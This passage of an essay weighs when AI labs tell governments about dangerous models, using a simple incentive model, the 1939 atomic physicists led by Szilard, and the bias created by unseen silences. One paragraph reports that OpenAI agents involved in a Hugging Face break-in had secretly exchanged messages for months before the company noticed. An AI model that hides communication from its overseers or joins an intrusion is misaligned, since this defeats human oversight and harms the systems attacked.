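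A lab may also find some officials friendlier than others. In April 2026 an administration official told Axios that "there's progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon, and that every other agency wanted to use Anthropic's technology. Axios reported that even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. A lab can lower $q$ by choosing whom to tell first, although it can't stop those officials from telling others.

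The courts offer less certain protection, as the conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic show.

### What the model leaves out

Lab leaders may tell the government because they think it is right. We could add a number for principle to the formula, but if we chose it after the decision, we could make it fit any decision. A lab that told the government when its other interests favoured silence would be better evidence. If the tight-lipped lab told despite an expected loss of 20, acting on principle would be worth at least 20 to its leaders. None of the real cases clearly passes this test.

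The leaders themselves also have to estimate the quantities, and they benefit from some answers more than others. They might persuade themselves that the model is less dangerous than it looks, or that officials would only misuse it. OpenAI's executives may have been right about the hacker in 2023, but their conclusion also let them avoid calling the FBI.

The model treats a lab as one person, but leaders disagree, and those who lose an argument can go to the government on their own. If five executives know the secret and each has an independent 20% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. But if the lab waits to tell the government until all five agree, any one of them can prevent it.

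A lab might also cross a dangerous threshold without noticing, and its leaders would then not know they had to decide whether to bring in the government. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover until early July that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had been exchanging messages. In late August, OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

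Better tests would help only to a limited extent. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, observes that benchmarks often miss important abilities. It is also hard to convert a benchmark score into a level of risk, and harder still to choose the score at which a government should step in.

### The physicists of 1939

A few physicists, several of them refugees from Europe, understood before American officials did that an atomic bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, led their dealings with governments. In 1933 he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms.

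Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and offered the patent to the British government for free so that it could be kept secret. The War Office refused in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted the following February, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Szilard voluntarily gave a government legal control over his idea, which no AI lab has done with a model. But he had no company to lose, and nobody yet knew how to make the reaction work.

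Szilard nearly gave up on the idea just before it became practical. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, as he recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940*. He then learned that German chemists had split uranium, and cancelled the letter by telegram. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn showed at Columbia University that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard paid for the experiment with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor friend.

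The physicists disagreed about how seriously to take the danger. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if "we may die of it". Szilard wanted to keep the results secret, and the Columbia researchers agreed to delay their papers. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to cooperate and published its own results, so the attempt at secrecy soon failed.

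That spring Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, argued that the matter was too serious for them to handle without informing the government. Fermi briefed a Navy committee, but nothing came of it. In July Szilard asked the Navy for money. An adviser told him that the Navy had almost no way to support such research but would like to hear about any useful results.

By then Szilard needed graphite and uranium that would cost about $35,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army turned him down. He and Wigner also feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, so they asked Albert Einstein to help warn Belgium. This led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which the economist Alexander Sachs delivered on 11 October.

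Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met on 21 October. Szilard recalled that the physicists had meant to ask only for the government's "blessing", which would help them raise money from private foundations. He had just asked the chemical company Union Carbide to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, but it was willing only to sell him some.

Money came up by accident at the committee meeting. An Army officer lectured the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut, and the officer gave way. The committee promised the physicists $6,000. According to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a memorandum of 20 February 1940 records that the Army and Navy had transferred the money.

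Szilard had heard nothing from Washington for months, so that February he sent a journal a paper on how to build a chain reaction. Einstein then wrote that the paper would be published if the government was not interested. The committee met again as a result, but the research stalled again later that year. Officials dissolved a technical subcommittee because they feared embarrassment if Congress learned that the government had spent heavily on the advice of foreigners and recent citizens.

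The physicists went to the government partly because they couldn't pay for the work themselves. But Wigner's reasons had more to do with principle than need. He wanted to inform the government before they were asking it for money, and in October they still hoped to rely on private funds.

The leading labs can raise money from investors, so for now they need government money less than Szilard did. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning potentially record-breaking share offerings, and Anthropic's raised more than $100 billion two months later. A lab might still want public money for a much larger project, or if investors lost confidence.

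The labs still need something like the government's approval. The Cairo Review notes that they want government support with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. They also need officials not to obstruct sales of their strongest models, unless the labs keep those models for their own research.

The physicists also had much less to lose than a lab's founders do. In the model's terms, $h$ was large and $K$ was small. Even so, Szilard eventually suffered for going to the government. General Leslie Groves, who led the bomb project for the Army, distrusted him and in October 1942 drafted a letter asking that Szilard be interned as an "enemy alien". A colleague's telegram stopped Groves from sending it, but he kept Szilard under surveillance. In 1945 Szilard petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan.

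### The silences nobody hears about

Known cases can make labs look more open than they are. A lab's disclosure to the government usually becomes public eventually, but the public doesn't find out when a lab successfully keeps quiet.

Suppose 20 labs each discover something dangerous. Ten tell the government and ten stay silent. If every report becomes public but only two of the silent labs are found out, outsiders will know of ten labs that reported and two that didn't. It will look as if 83% of labs tell the government, when only half do. If none of the silent labs were found out, the figure would appear to be 100%.

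The distortion is worst when discovery is unlikely, because a lab is then more likely to keep quiet and outsiders are less likely to learn that it did.

Some reports to the government also stay secret, which has the opposite effect. Officials knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, and labs may have reported other findings that remain classified. If only half of the ten reports became public, outsiders would know of five reports and two cases where a lab stayed silent. They would conclude that labs told the government 71% of the time, which is closer to the true rate but still too high.

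OpenAI's executives told staff about the company's 2023 breach but did not call the authorities. The breach became public about 15 months later, when two people described it to The New York Times. If they had kept quiet, the public record would not include this case.

The record of 1939 is more complete because Szilard later described his failed attempts as well as the letter that worked. Among the AI labs, only OpenAI's early years are comparably well documented, largely because of Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI had no dangerous model to hide at the time.
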